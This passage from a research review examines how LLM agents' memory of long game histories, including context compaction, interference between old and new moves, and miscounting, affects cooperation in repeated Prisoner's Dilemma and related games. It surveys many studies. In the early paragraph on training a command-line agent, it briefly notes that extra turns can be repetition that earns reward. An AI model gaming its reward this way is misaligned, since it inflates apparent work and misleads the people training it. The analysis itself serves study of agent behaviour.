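A summary that leaves out something critical can also make an agent repeat work. In *CompAct-Bench*, failed runs with such an omission were 18 percentage points more likely to include repeated work than failed runs without one.

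Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, report an extreme case of lost history from training a command-line agent. The summary length they had requested did not match the context budget, and 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed. The program then kept only a short fragment of the history. Agents repeated completed work, their average number of turns rose from 22 to 30, and more of them ran out of time. Training was also changing the model's weights, so lost history may not explain the whole increase. Yang and colleagues warn that extra turns can mean useful work, repetition that earns reward, or a memory failure, and that penalizing long runs would not repair the memory.

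Some agents cope with compaction better than others. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) tested it on agents that analyze data and found little change in the strongest group, but among agents that tended to stop early, the share of long, repetitive runs rose from 11% to 23%.

### What a summary has room for

Even a perfect summarizer cannot preserve the answer to every question. Tirmazi and colleagues compare compaction to a problem in which Alice, who knows the whole history, writes Bob a message of limited length. Bob must then answer a question from that message alone, and Alice doesn't know the question when she writes. The paper proves that the shortest summary that keeps errors below a chosen rate is exactly as long as Alice's shortest message for the same rate. Mathematicians have already worked out this length for many kinds of question.

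In a game of 500 rounds, a summary needs only one bit to record whether the partner has ever defected. Recording the number of defections takes 9 bits, because there are 501 possible values. But if someone may later ask about any single round, and any pattern of moves is possible, the summary needs at least 500 bits, one per round, to guarantee a correct answer.

Tirmazi and colleagues also tested Anthropic's compaction with Claude Opus 4.8. They put 15,000 web addresses in the context and specified that they would later ask only whether a given address was on the list. The model was wrong 2% of the time with the full list in context and 51% to 56% of the time after compaction, which is no better than guessing. A standard data structure the same size as the summary would have been wrong about a third of the time. The summaries mostly described the kinds of addresses on the list, which helped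 little in checking a particular one.

A truce takes far less space to record than 15,000 addresses. When Chen allowed summaries of 300 words, 12% of them still lacked the rule, although it would have fit easily. With a limit of 15 words, which left hardly any room for the rule, 77% lacked it. Lack of space can explain why a summary loses the details of hundreds of rounds, but a one-sentence promise is usually lost because the summarizer selected other content.

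### A truce missing at round 120

Suppose two agents play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, and each round adds 300 tokens to the context. Both defect in rounds 1 to 4. In round 5, they agree on a truce in which both cooperate and neither retaliates for a single defection. One agent then defects by accident in rounds 30, 50, 70, 90 and 110, and the other cooperates in the next round each time.

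The agent's program compacts the context when it reaches 36,000 tokens, which is 90% of the model's 40,000-token window. This happens after round 120. The new summary is accurate but leaves out the truce. It includes the agent's goal of scoring as many points as possible and the partner's lead of 362 points to 337. It also includes the facts that both players defected in the first four rounds and have mostly cooperated since, and that the partner defected in five later rounds.

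Nothing changes at first, because both players keep cooperating. In round 130, the partner defects by accident again, and in round 131 the agent retaliates, although it forgave all five earlier defections. An observer might think the agent had finally learned not to let its partner exploit it.

In a gradual decline, the agent might forgive most early defections, fewer around round 70 and fewer still by round 110, with no sudden change at round 120. Compaction also shortens the context from 36,000 tokens to perhaps 1,000, so if length had been the problem, the agent should keep its promise more reliably just afterward.

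Averaging across runs can hide an abrupt change in behavior. Suppose that in 100 runs, each agent stops forgiving when its context is compacted, and the compactions are spread evenly between rounds 80 and 160. Plotted by round number, the share of agents that forgive falls steadily from 100% to zero, even though each agent changed abruptly. Aligning the runs by when compaction occurred makes the abrupt change visible again.

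Compaction also removed the agent's earlier examples of forgiveness and changed how the partner was described, so the timing alone does not prove that the missing truce caused the change. To check, the experimenter can copy the run just before round 131 and add one sentence about the truce to the summary. If the agent reliably forgives with that sentence and retaliates without it, omitting the truce caused the change.

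## Misremembering what a partner did

The summary in the truce example described the partner accurately and left out only the agreement. An agent can also misremember what its partner did, even while the full log is still in its context. It might report a betrayal that never happened or overlook a real one, and then apply its strategy correctly to a false record.

Remembering a partner involves at least four tasks, and strategies differ in which of them they need.

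| Task | Example question | An agent that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| **Latest move** | What did the partner just do? | One that plays tit-for-tat |
| **Move in a given round** | Did the partner cooperate in round 212? | One that is arguing with its partner about a past round |
| **Overall rate** | How often has the partner cooperated? | One that cooperates only with partners who do so 90% of the time |
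| **Who did what** | Which of the five players broke the agreement? | One that punishes a single member of a group |

Grim trigger needs a simple form of counting, since the player must know whether the number of defections is zero.

### A quiz on 100 rounds

*Nicer Than Humans* comes closest to a direct test, though the models it used (Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5) are long out of date. In three 100-round games against a partner that moved at random, the researchers asked the models at every round about the rules, each player's move and points in every past round, and the totals so far. These questions replaced the request for a move, much like a forked probe.

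Most accuracies were between 80% and 100%. For single moves, guessing between two equally likely options is right half the time, so a model that knew only 60% of the moves and guessed the rest would still score 80%. The figures are averages over the whole game, so they don't show whether accuracy was lower in round 100 than in round 10.

Llama 2 did much worse on questions about the totals when an earlier prompt left it to add up the points itself. The final prompt stated the totals, so the model only had to copy them, and its answers became nearly perfect.

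No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested models' recall of individual moves over hundreds of rounds. Many recent experiments avoid long histories by showing models only part of the log. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) shows the last ten rounds of a 30-round game, and the prompt in *The Memory Curse* (2026) also lists only a set number of recent rounds. The claim that current models misremember their partners' moves late in long games is therefore inferred from other kinds of test.

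### When old values crowd out the newest

A partner's latest move competes with all of that partner's earlier moves, even though it should be the easiest to remember. Psychologists call it proactive interference when older information gets in the way of newer information.

*Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) tested whether models could give the latest value in each category after reading a stream of entries such as "visual art: Pollock" and, some lines later, "visual art: Basquiat". The stream covered 46 categories in shuffled order, with 3 to 400 values each. Accuracy fell by about the same amount each time the number of values per category doubled. Most wrong answers were older values from the right category, but at the highest counts models increasingly gave values that had never appeared.

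More values also make the input longer. To separate the two effects, Wang and Sun kept the stream the same length and varied only how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was right almost every time with two categories and less than 5% of the time with 46.

This result is reassuring for two-player games, because an agent with one partner is much closer to the easy condition. Each category in that condition had at least 124 outdated values, yet they did little harm. The model had trouble when it had to keep track of many categories at once.

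Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, ran a similar test on 39 models and also asked for the first value in each category. With three values per category, average accuracy was about 94% for both questions. With 300, it was 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. When models got the latest value wrong, 56% of the errors were other values from the same category, 0.2% were invented values, and most of the rest were missing answers.

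Proactive interference varies widely between models, which the averages don't show. On a summary measure with a maximum of about 188, OpenAI's o1 scored 186 for first values and 22 for latest values, while the newer Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178 and 170. The best models of late 2026 may therefore show little interference.

A partner's latest move is also easier to find in an ordinary game log because it is always in the last entry, whereas a category's latest value in the shuffled stream can be dozens of lines from the end. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read each of the opponent's past moves from Llama 3.1 70B's internal activity at round 15 of a repeated game. The probes learned to read the first and latest moves fastest and those from the middle rounds slowest. This pattern fits the U-shaped curve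 that Liu and colleagues found in question answering, although a probe shows what information is easy to extract from a model, which may differ from what the model would answer.

If interference affects a tit-for-tat player, it will mostly look like forgiveness. Suppose the partner has cooperated in 95% of earlier rounds, and the agent sometimes mistakes a random earlier move for the latest one. If the latest move was a cooperation, the mistake changes nothing 95% of the time, but if it was a defection, the agent recalls a cooperation 95% of the time and fails to retaliate. An experimenter who tests recall only with a partner that rarely changes its move will therefore miss most of these mistakes.

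Wang and Sun found that telling the model to forget the old values barely helped. They got better results by inserting a fake exchange in which the model had already reported all the values and the user then began a new list. This let Gemini 2.0 Flash do as well with 150 values per category as it normally did with 30 to 45. An agent playing tit-for-tat could use a break like this, but one playing grim trigger might then disregard the early defection it needs to remember.

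### Counting cooperations

An agent has to use the whole log to find a partner's rate of cooperation. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests models on questions of this kind. The input is a long list of short texts, such as news items or app reviews, each with a date and a user's ID. The model has to sort the texts into classes, which is easy for any single text, and then answer questions about the totals, such as how many are positive, which class is most common for certain users, or whether a class became more common after a given date.

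| Average score | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 |
| **GPT-5** | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 |

Adding the correct class to every text raised scores by only 1 to 11 points, depending on the model, so the main difficulty was finding the right entries and adding them up. A game log already labels every move in the same way, but this makes counting a partner's cooperative moves only a little easier.

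If the number of entries matters more than the number of tokens, as it did in Jain and Velingker's word lists, the middle column is the better comparison for the terse 500-round log. Most texts in Oolong take 40 to 90 tokens, so 500 of them would fill 20,000 to 45,000 tokens. The log is only 10,000 tokens long, so the first column might be the closer match by length.

These scores probably exaggerate the harm to an agent that needs only a rough rate. Oolong multiplies the score for a numerical answer by 0.75 for each unit of error. If a partner cooperated in 480 of 500 rounds and the agent answers 475, it scores 0.24 out of 1. But its answer implies a cooperation rate of 95% instead of 96%, and hardly any strategy would respond differently to those two rates.

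Some models also lost points by not answering. At 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 attempted 32% of the questions and got 53% of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 45% right. Gemini 3 Pro did not answer 45% of the questions at that length because it used up its output allowance on reasoning. All four models in the table date from 2025, so current ones may well do better.

An agent might also estimate the rate without counting, by adjusting its view of the partner after each move. Sobotka and colleagues measured how well models do this when the opponent is one of two known types. They compared the changes in each model's estimate with the changes Bayes' theorem prescribes. For estimates read from the models' internal activity, the correlation between the actual and prescribed changes fell to less than half its initial value by round 10. In Llama 3.1 70B, later moves also shifted the estimate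 less than they should have.

An agent like this would be slow to notice that a partner had changed. But ten rounds take up very little text, so a long context cannot be the cause. The models are also fairly small, with at most 70 billion parameters.

### Keeping several partners apart

In a group, the agent has to attach each move to the right player. Wang and Sun's fixed-length experiment suggests this could get harder with more players, because accuracy fell as the model had to report on more categories in the same text. The result may not carry over to a five-player game, since five is far fewer than 46 categories and the model tested, Llama 4 Maverick, is no longer a leading one.

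Chattaraj and Raj found that under 1% of models' errors were values from the wrong category. That finding may not apply to games. A value such as "Pollock" could not be a landform, so the value itself indicates its category. But when every player chooses between the same two moves, only the name beside a defection shows whether player 3 or player 4 made it.

The second half of Oolong is closer to a real group conversation because it uses transcripts of a role-playing show in which several people talk over one another, change their minds and sometimes revise events afterward. The questions are about things like dice rolls and the spells characters cast. GPT-5's score fell from 58.7 on one episode (about 55,000 tokens) to 36.5 on three, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 64.7 to 54.1.

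GPT-5 scored 16 to 18 points lower when it could look up passages in the transcript and run code than when it read the transcript directly. A script can count moves in a log with a fixed format, but it cannot easily determine from a conversation whether someone cast a spell, discussed casting it or took it back. Agents that negotiate in free text also produce conversational records.

### How a long log exposes grim trigger

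Even if a model reads every entry as reliably in round 500 as in round 20, a strategy that depends on the whole log becomes more fragile. Suppose the partner has always cooperated, and the agent misreads each cooperation as a defection with probability *p*. If the errors are independent, the chance that it sees at least one false defection in *n* records is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.1%, this gives the following.

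| Records the agent reads | 1 | 20 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance of a false defection** | 0.1% | 2.0% | 9.5% | 39.4% |

A tit-for-tat player reads only one record per move, so its risk of a mistake stays at 0.1% per round throughout the game. Over 500 rounds, it has about a 39% chance of making at least one mistake. By contrast, a grim-trigger player that checks the full log is about 20 times as likely to make a mistake with 500 records as with 20.

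The table describes a single reading, but an agent normally receives the log again before every move. If it made fresh errors each time, more than half of all grim-trigger players would have seen a false defection by round 38. If it misread the same records in the same way each time, the chance of seeing one would be 39% over the whole game. The actual risk is probably between these, since the model processes nearly the same text each round. One false reading is enough to end cooperation, because the agent defects and the partner is likely to respond.

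The result depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. Errors might come in bunches, for example if the agent confuses its own column with its partner's and misreads every record at once. The chance of at least one false defection in 500 records could then be as low as 0.1%, even with the same average error rate. If no two errors ever occurred in the same reading, it would be 50%. The value of *p* is only an illustration, since nobody seems to have measured it in a long game.

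This calculation offers an explanation for late defections other than context rot. The agent has more records to misread, even though it reads each one as accurately as before. A control that pads a 20-round log with weather reports can distinguish the two. The padding makes the log longer without adding records, so the risk should stay at 2% unless length itself makes the model less accurate.

An agent can avoid this problem by playing grim trigger based only on the previous round, because it then reads just two moves, however long the game has lasted. A strategy based on the partner's rate of cooperation is also safe from rare misreadings, because one false defection in 500 moves changes the rate by only 0.2 percentage points.

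### A missed defection looks like forgiveness

An agent can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose the partner defected once, in round 12, and the grim-trigger player overlooks that defection in round 400 and cooperates. An observer who sees only the moves would say that the agent had forgiven its partner, or had learned that holding a grudge lowers its score.

Missed defections are better evidence of a decline in recall than false alarms. False alarms become more likely simply because a longer log has more entries to misread, but an agent that overlooks an early defection has misread a single record, whether the log has 20 entries or 500. If agents overlook that defection more often as the game goes on, they must be reading its record less reliably. The cause could be the length of the log or the many similar entries around the record, which act as distractors.

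In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) collected nearly 32,000 moves, each with a written reason, from models playing repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. In one very short match, an OpenAI model's partner defected in round 4. In round 5, the model cooperated again, writing that both players had cooperated consistently.

Payne and Alloui-Cros describe such errors as very rare but don't give a count. They had other models check a tenth of the reasons for mentions of the time horizon and the opponent's strategy, but not for accuracy. At least one of the reasons they print as an example of good reasoning contradicts itself. Claude 3 Haiku wrote that its opponent had defected four times and cooperated twice, then that the opponent had cooperated three times in the past four rounds. The models are old. Their matches lasted 30 rounds at most, and usually far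 fewer, so long contexts did not cause these errors.

Errors like these affect how researchers describe a model's character. Payne and Alloui-Cros measured forgiveness as the share of times a model cooperated right after its partner had exploited it. This measure also counts cases where the model cooperated because it missed the defection. In one tournament with a 10% chance of ending after each round, the rate was 3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 16% for GPT-4o-mini. In a later tournament with the same chance of ending but a different mix of players, it was 9% for Gemini, 47% for GPT-4o-mini and 63% for Claude 3 Haiku. A forked probe that asks what the partner did in the last round would help distinguish forgiveness from error. If the agent answers "defected", it probably chose to forgive.

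### When the program keeps the score

When moves have a fixed format, a developer can avoid this problem by having a program count them perfectly and give the agent the totals. A single line stating that the partner has defected once, in round 12, contains everything a grim-trigger player needs to know about its partner.

The totals have to cover the right rounds, though. The example prompt in *Nicer Than Humans* is for round 7 and shows rounds 2 to 6. The totals below it cover only those five rounds, so they leave out round 1. If the partner's only defection was in round 1, a grim-trigger player would see no defections.

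An agent can also play badly when its prompt includes correct totals. The same researchers had Llama 2 play against a partner that always defected. With the last ten rounds in its prompt, Llama 2 switched to defection and stayed there. With the full log, it switched within about ten rounds but then drifted back to cooperation, and it cooperated almost every time after round 50. The prompt included the totals, and the partner had never cooperated, so Llama 2 could not have mistaken an earlier cooperative move for the latest one. The researchers suggest that Llama 2 had a built-in preference for cooperation and made poor use of long prompts. Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 didn't drift back, so even in 2024 not all models failed this way.

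*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared games with and without totals in newer models. Two copies of a model played ten rounds, with the log formatted as a table. Adding the totals, which gave each player's number of moves, rate of cooperation and points, changed the share of cooperative moves as follows.

| Change in cooperation with totals | Percentage points |
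|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2** | −1.3 |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | +2.7 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | +10.7 |
| **DeepSeek V3.2** | +1.0 |

Only the small drop in GPT-5.2 was statistically significant. With 30 games per condition, the larger change in Gemini could be chance. The totals had far less effect than the wording of the instructions. When Ye and colleagues rewrote GPT-5.2's instructions as bullet points, cooperation fell by 75 points. But ten rounds are easy to count, so the totals could add little. The experiment would be more informative with 500 rounds.

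Sobotka and colleagues tried something similar with estimates instead of totals. They read a model's estimate of hidden facts, such as the opponent's strategy, from its internal activity and wrote it into the prompt. This changed the model's moves considerably but did not consistently raise its score. Yet in repeated games, choosing the best response to the same internal estimate would have beaten the model's own play about 95% of the time. This suggests that much of these models' difficulty was in acting on the information.

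Totals also discard the order of events. A partner that defected in the first 20 rounds and then cooperated for 480 has the same total as one that cooperated for 480 rounds and then defected in the last 20. The first partner has probably settled into cooperating, while the second has probably stopped. Totals also leave out whether the agent provoked a defection and whether the partner apologized for it.

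An experimenter can test whether miscounting causes an agent to change strategy late in a run by giving it an accurate count of its partner's past moves before every move. If the agent still changes strategy, miscounting cannot be the reason. If the change disappears, faulty memory is a plausible cause, although the added line might also have reminded the agent to consider the partner's record. One way to check is to add a line of the same length that tells the agent to consider the partner's record but gives no numbers.

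## Cooperation when agents see more of the past

An agent that reads its record correctly can still cooperate less as the record grows, because it has more past defections to respond to. *The Memory Curse* had language models play repeated games and varied how many past rounds each agent saw. Cooperation often fell as agents saw more rounds, in some cases from over 90% to less than 10%. This is strong evidence that the content of a history can affect behavior. But the longest histories were only about 2,000 tokens, so the study provides little evidence about long contexts.

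### Four games and up to 80 visible rounds

The researchers tested seven open models, released between 2023 and 2025, and had copies of the same model play one another. Agents saw the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds of a game that could last up to 500. In the prompt, the researchers asked the agents to maximize their long-run payoff, told them there was a 99% chance of another round, and had them reason briefly before each move. They ran each combination of model, game and history length three times.

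- **Prisoner's Dilemma:** The payoffs are 300, 200, 100 and 0 points in place of the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0.
- **Public goods:** Three players each keep a point or put it into a pool, which grows by half before all three share it equally. Each point contributed returns only half a point to its contributor.
- **Traveler's Dilemma:** Two players each claim 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. Both receive the lower claim, but the lower claimant gets a bonus of 2 and the higher claimant a penalty of 2. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation.
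- **Trust game:** Mutual cooperation pays 10 points each and mutual defection 4. One player can get 20 by defecting against a cooperator, but the other can get only 6.

The table shows how often agents cooperated when they saw 2 rounds and when they saw 80.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-OSS-20B** | 92.1 → 20.6% | 43.5 → 5.2% | 42.0 → 2.7% | 28.7 → 3.4% |
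| **GPT-OSS-120B** | 100 → 100% | 75.4 → 4.0% | 92.8 → 12.6% | 92.7 → 7.3% |
| **Gemma-3-12B** | 100 → 100% | 74.0 → 53.0% | 70.3 → 35.3% | 51.2 → 9.5% |
| **Llama-4-Scout** | 100 → 100% | 82.6 → 45.8% | 99.2 → 100% | 45.0 → 2.2% |
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 100 → 100% | 99.8 → 100% | 100 → 100% | 50.8 → 6.9% |
| **Qwen2.5-Coder-32B** | 100 → 100% | 99.2 → 97.9% | 88.9 → 8.0% | 98.0 → 98.3% |
| **Mistral-7B** | 96.9 → 85.3% | 74.9 → 50.3% | 25.2 → 16.6% | 37.8 → 34.8% |

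By the paper's count, cooperation declined in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. It fell by more than 20 points in 15 of them. The other three all involve Mistral-7B, whose cooperation in the trust game fell by only 3 points.

Five of the seven models almost always cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma when they could see at least one past round. They cooperated as much after seeing 80 lines of unbroken cooperation as after one or two, which is some evidence that a longer record doesn't by itself reduce cooperation. Their records contained almost no defections, so the results don't show whether they would keep cooperating after seeing many defections.

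### A short context by any standard

Each line of the log gives a round number, the players' moves and a payoff in roughly 20 tokens, so 80 lines take about 1,600 tokens. When the researchers later trained a model on reasoning from the public goods game, 99% of the examples fit within 3,072 tokens.

Input length fits the pattern of these results poorly as an explanation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation fell from 84.9% with three visible rounds to 36.2% with five, though the input grew by only about 40 tokens. Cooperation was 16.7% with 20 rounds and 20.6% with 80, so showing 60 more rounds did not lower it further. Leading models can also find a fact in inputs hundreds of times as long as these. The models tested here are weaker, however, and accuracy on some logic tests falls by the time inputs reach 2,600 tokens, so an effect of length is still possible.

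A simpler explanation is that a longer history keeps old defections in view. Suppose each of two players defects by accident in 1% of rounds. An agent that sees the last 2 rounds has a 4% chance of seeing at least one accidental defection, while an agent that sees the last 80 has an 80% chance. If the second agent responds by defecting, its own defections also stay in view for 80 rounds, and defections may soon make up most of the log.

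### Fewer words about trust

To look for signs of this process, the researchers counted cooperative words, such as "trust" and "mutual", and defensive words, such as "risk" and "betray", in the agents' written reasoning. In GPT-OSS-20B, cooperative words fell from 35.6 per 1,000 with 2 visible rounds to 15.3 with 80. Defensive words also fell slightly, from 14.4 to 12.9, so the agents were not writing more about threats.

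The paper also counted forward-looking words, such as "future" and "signal", and words about risk and past patterns. When agents could see 80 past rounds, forward-looking words made up 50% of the two groups combined in the ten combinations the paper calls immune, and 34% in the others.

These counts don't show that a change in reasoning caused the defections, because an agent already stuck in mutual defection has little cooperation to write about. The word lists are also crude. They class "consistently" as backward-looking, but Llama-4-Scout used it to defend its cooperation in the Traveler's Dilemma, noting that both players had "consistently" made the highest claim.

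The printed examples have a similar weakness. One compares Gemma in round 3, when it saw 2 rounds and tried to restore cooperation, with Gemma in round 256, when it saw 80 and kept defecting. The difference in behavior could come from the history length or from what had happened in the game by then.

### Short and long histories in the same game

The researchers also had agents that saw 2 past rounds play with agents that saw 80. In the trust game, the agent with the longer history cooperated less than its partner in all five models tested, by 10 to 28 percentage points. With Llama-4-Scout, for example, it cooperated 4.2% of the time and its partner 32.3%.

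But the agent with the short history was always Player 1, and the two roles have different payoffs. If only Player 2 can earn 20 points by defecting, part of the gap comes from the role. Swapping the agents' roles would show how much.

The public goods game avoids this problem because all three players have the same payoffs. When one agent with a short history played two with long histories, GPT-OSS-20B contributed 37.7% of the time with the short history and 5.0% with the long one. The gap was 22 percentage points in Mistral, 5 in Gemma, and less than 1 in the two Llama models.

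The researchers conclude that agents with long histories spread distrust through the group. The GPT-OSS-20B results mostly fit this conclusion, since cooperation fell from 47.4% with three short-history agents to 28.2% with two and 15.9% with one. The Llama-4-Scout results do not fit it, because cooperation rose over the same steps from 82.6% to 88.7% and then 90.1%, and fell to 45.8% only when all three agents had long histories.

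### The same length with a friendlier past

The best test of whether the log's content or its length affects cooperation kept the log at 80 rounds but replaced the older rounds with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. The table shows cooperation rates in the trust game. The last column comes from the main experiment and shows the rate when agents saw only 2 real rounds.

| Real rounds shown | 2 of 80 | 10 of 80 | 40 of 80 | All 80 | Only 2 |
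|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 97.4% | 65.8% | 31.6% | 6.9% | 50.8% |
| **Llama-4-Scout** | 87.9% | 70.8% | 11.6% | 2.2% | 45.0% |
| **Gemma-3-12B** | 84.0% | 46.0% | 10.6% | 9.5% | 51.2% |
| **Mistral-7B** | 45.4% | 32.7% | 28.5% | 34.8% | 37.8% |
| **GPT-OSS-20B** | 36.3% | 26.4% | 13.5% | 3.4% | 28.7% |

The content of the record matters, because cooperation varied widely while the number of lines stayed the same. A further test in the Traveler's Dilemma makes it unlikely that the invented rounds affected the agents simply by being artificial. The researchers compared 78 invented rounds of full cooperation with 78 that mixed the highest and lowest claims in proportions based on real play. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 41.8% of the time with the fully cooperative record and 3.1% with the mixed one. Mistral cooperated 52.4% and 28.8% of the time, respectively.

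These results rule out length as the only cause, but length could still contribute, even though the paper concludes that they rule out length effects. Adding 78 invented cooperative rounds to 2 real ones raised cooperation in all five models (first and last columns), so any harm from the extra text was smaller than the benefit of its content.

Measuring that harm would require a padding control, in which agents see 2 real rounds plus neutral text as long as the other 78 rounds. If Gemma still cooperated about half the time, length would have little effect at this scale. If its cooperation fell to 30%, length alone would account for about half of the drop from 51.2% to 9.5%.

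### Removing the reasoning, then retraining it

In another test, the prompt told the agents to give only their move. With 80 visible rounds, cooperation was higher without written reasoning in 17 of the 28 combinations, lower in 4 and the same in 7. The largest difference was in the trust game, where Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time without reasoning and 6.9% of the time with it.

For each model, the paper highlights the game in which reasoning did the most harm, which makes the effect look more consistent than it was. In the public goods game, for example, Gemma contributed 53% of the time with reasoning and never without it.

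Leaving out the reasoning did not always remove the effect of history length. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma still fell from 96.8% with 2 visible rounds to 25.3% with 80, a drop of 71.5 points, the same as with reasoning. However, the GPT-OSS models are designed to reason before they answer, so they may still have done so without showing it.

The researchers then tested whether thinking about the future helps agents keep cooperating. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 1,751 pieces of reasoning from the public goods game, chosen because they discussed long-term consequences. The table shows cooperation when agents could see 80 rounds.

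| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 85.3% | 100% |
| **Public goods** | 50.3% | 99.9% |
| **Traveler's Dilemma** | 16.6% | 95.9% |
| **Trust game** | 34.8% | 100% |

The researchers did not select examples by the move the agent made, but 98% of the reasoning that met their standard ended in cooperation. The model may therefore have learned simply to cooperate. The researchers argue against this, saying the effect carried over to games with different move labels. But in the printed rules, the cooperative move is "A0" in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game, as it was in training.

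The Traveler's Dilemma is the most informative case because only it uses a different label. Cooperation there rose at every history length, so the model learned more than a label. But at three of the lengths, 12% to 25% of runs still collapsed into a race to the lowest claim. Training another copy on cooperative examples that never mention the future would help show whether reasoning about the future matters, because a model that had learned to cooperate regardless of the record would also seem unaffected by long histories.

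### Three records per neighbor can be enough

Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, found an even steeper decline with much shorter histories. They placed 100 agents running on the now outdated Gemini 2.0 Flash on a simulated plane for 500 steps. At each step, an agent saw its neighbors' current moves and up to three past encounters with each of them, then decided where to go and whether to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma with everyone nearby. In the main experiment, each agent also had a randomly drawn personality.

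| Past encounters shown per neighbor | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation with personalities** | 89.9% | 26.0% | 13.9% | 7.8% |
| **Average neighbors with personalities** | 17.6 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| **Cooperation without personalities** | 96.2% | 83.4% | 75.0% | 50.9% |

A long context cannot explain this. The prompts of agents that saw three encounters per neighbor contained only about seven past encounters on average, because those agents had so few neighbors. The agents with no history saw the current moves of about 18 neighbors and mostly cooperated.

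The agents' personalities probably made the decline steeper because some agents were disagreeable or anxious and started defecting early. The program also reversed 3% of moves at random, so even a group of cooperative agents would have had some defections in its history.

Hishiki and colleagues used a sentiment classifier to score how agents wrote about the past, from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). Over the first 30 steps, the average score was +0.49 when agents saw no history and −0.09 when they saw three past encounters. The researchers conclude that the model itself tends to interpret a longer history more negatively. But half of the agents started out defecting, so the early records already contained many defections, and an accurate account of a betrayal also sounds negative. The finding also comes from a single model, because the revised paper leaves out earlier results from a small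 Gemma model until the researchers can check them.

*CoopEval* (2026) showed agents 2, 3 or 4 past rounds and found that the number made little difference when agents kept playing the same partners. Under a reputation system, shorter records worked better. A range of 2 to 4 rounds is too narrow to test the large declines in *The Memory Curse*, where most of the models still cooperated fully in the Prisoner's Dilemma when they could see 5 past rounds.

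### People who see only a few rounds

In *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), human players also cooperated most when they saw a fairly short record of past play. In the experiment, 368 students played at least 150 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma in groups of eight, with a random, anonymous partner each round. Students saw the last 0 to 4 rounds they had played with that partner. Cooperation over the second half of the game peaked at about 60% among students who saw two rounds, significantly higher than among those who saw none or four.

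This experiment varied how much history students could see, much as the model experiments did, and the students didn't have to remember anything. *The Memory Curse* cites it as evidence that long memories overwhelm people with noise and grudges, but four rounds on a screen are unlikely to overwhelm anyone. The decline in cooperation was also milder than in the model experiments, since cooperation eventually exceeded 50% in every group that saw any history.

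Ma and colleagues explain the peak by two opposing effects. In their model, a typical player who sees *L* past rounds, in *n* of which the partner cooperated, cooperates with probability

(*n*/*L*)^(0.097*L*) × (1 − 0.30^*L*)

In the first factor, past defections reduce cooperation, and their effect grows with the length of the record. In the second, a longer record makes stable cooperation more secure. When the number of visible rounds increases from two to four, the probability of cooperation rises from 91% to 99% if the partner has always cooperated, but falls from 80% to 76% if the partner has cooperated half the time. More history can therefore strengthen or weaken cooperation, depending on what it contains.

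In game theory, cooperation can also last when players remember more of the past. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin et al., 2024) describes strategies that respond to a partner's last *n* moves and can sustain full cooperation. The partner can't do better against these strategies than by cooperating fully, even if it uses a longer memory. A long record harms cooperation when a player's strategy makes it too hard to recover from a defection.

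### One defection and no forgiveness

In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a simple program in ten-round games. The program defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection, although its log of earlier rounds had at most nine entries.

GPT-4 defected in every round even when it was told in the prompt that its partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, so it was not simply overlooking the partner's later cooperation. It did start to forgive when it was told that its partner could make mistakes.

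GPT-4 is long out of date, and the game had a known end after ten rounds. Under standard theory, the best strategy in such a game is to defect throughout, so GPT-4's behavior may not carry over to games with an uncertain end. The result still matters for long runs because unforgiving agents can become less cooperative over time even if their memory doesn't decline.

Suppose two grim-trigger players each have a 1% chance of defecting by accident in any round. The chance that they are still cooperating at the start of round *t* is

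0.99^(2(*t* − 1))

This is 83% at round 10, 14% at round 100 and 0.2% at round 300. Averaging over many games makes abrupt breaks look like a gradual decline, as it does with compactions that happen at different rounds.

### A larger window is not a later round

With a fixed history length, the input stops growing early in the run, so comparing lengths of 2 and 80 is different from comparing the start of a run with its end. *The Memory Curse* doesn't report cooperation round by round, but its appendix gives average payoffs in two forms that offer some indication of how cooperation changes during a run.

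One is an ordinary average over the run. The other gives each round 1% less weight than the one before. Over 500 rounds, the first 100 make up 20% of the ordinary average and 63.8% of the weighted one. If an agent earned *E* points per round in the first 100 rounds and *F* in the other 400, then

ordinary average = 0.2*E* + 0.8*F*

weighted average = 0.638*E* + 0.362*F*

Solving these equations gives a rough estimate of early and late payoffs, assuming that payoffs were steady within each stretch and that every game ran for 500 rounds. The 500-round figure fits the paper's total of about 378,000 pieces of reasoning, which is 500 for each of the 756 games in the main experiment.

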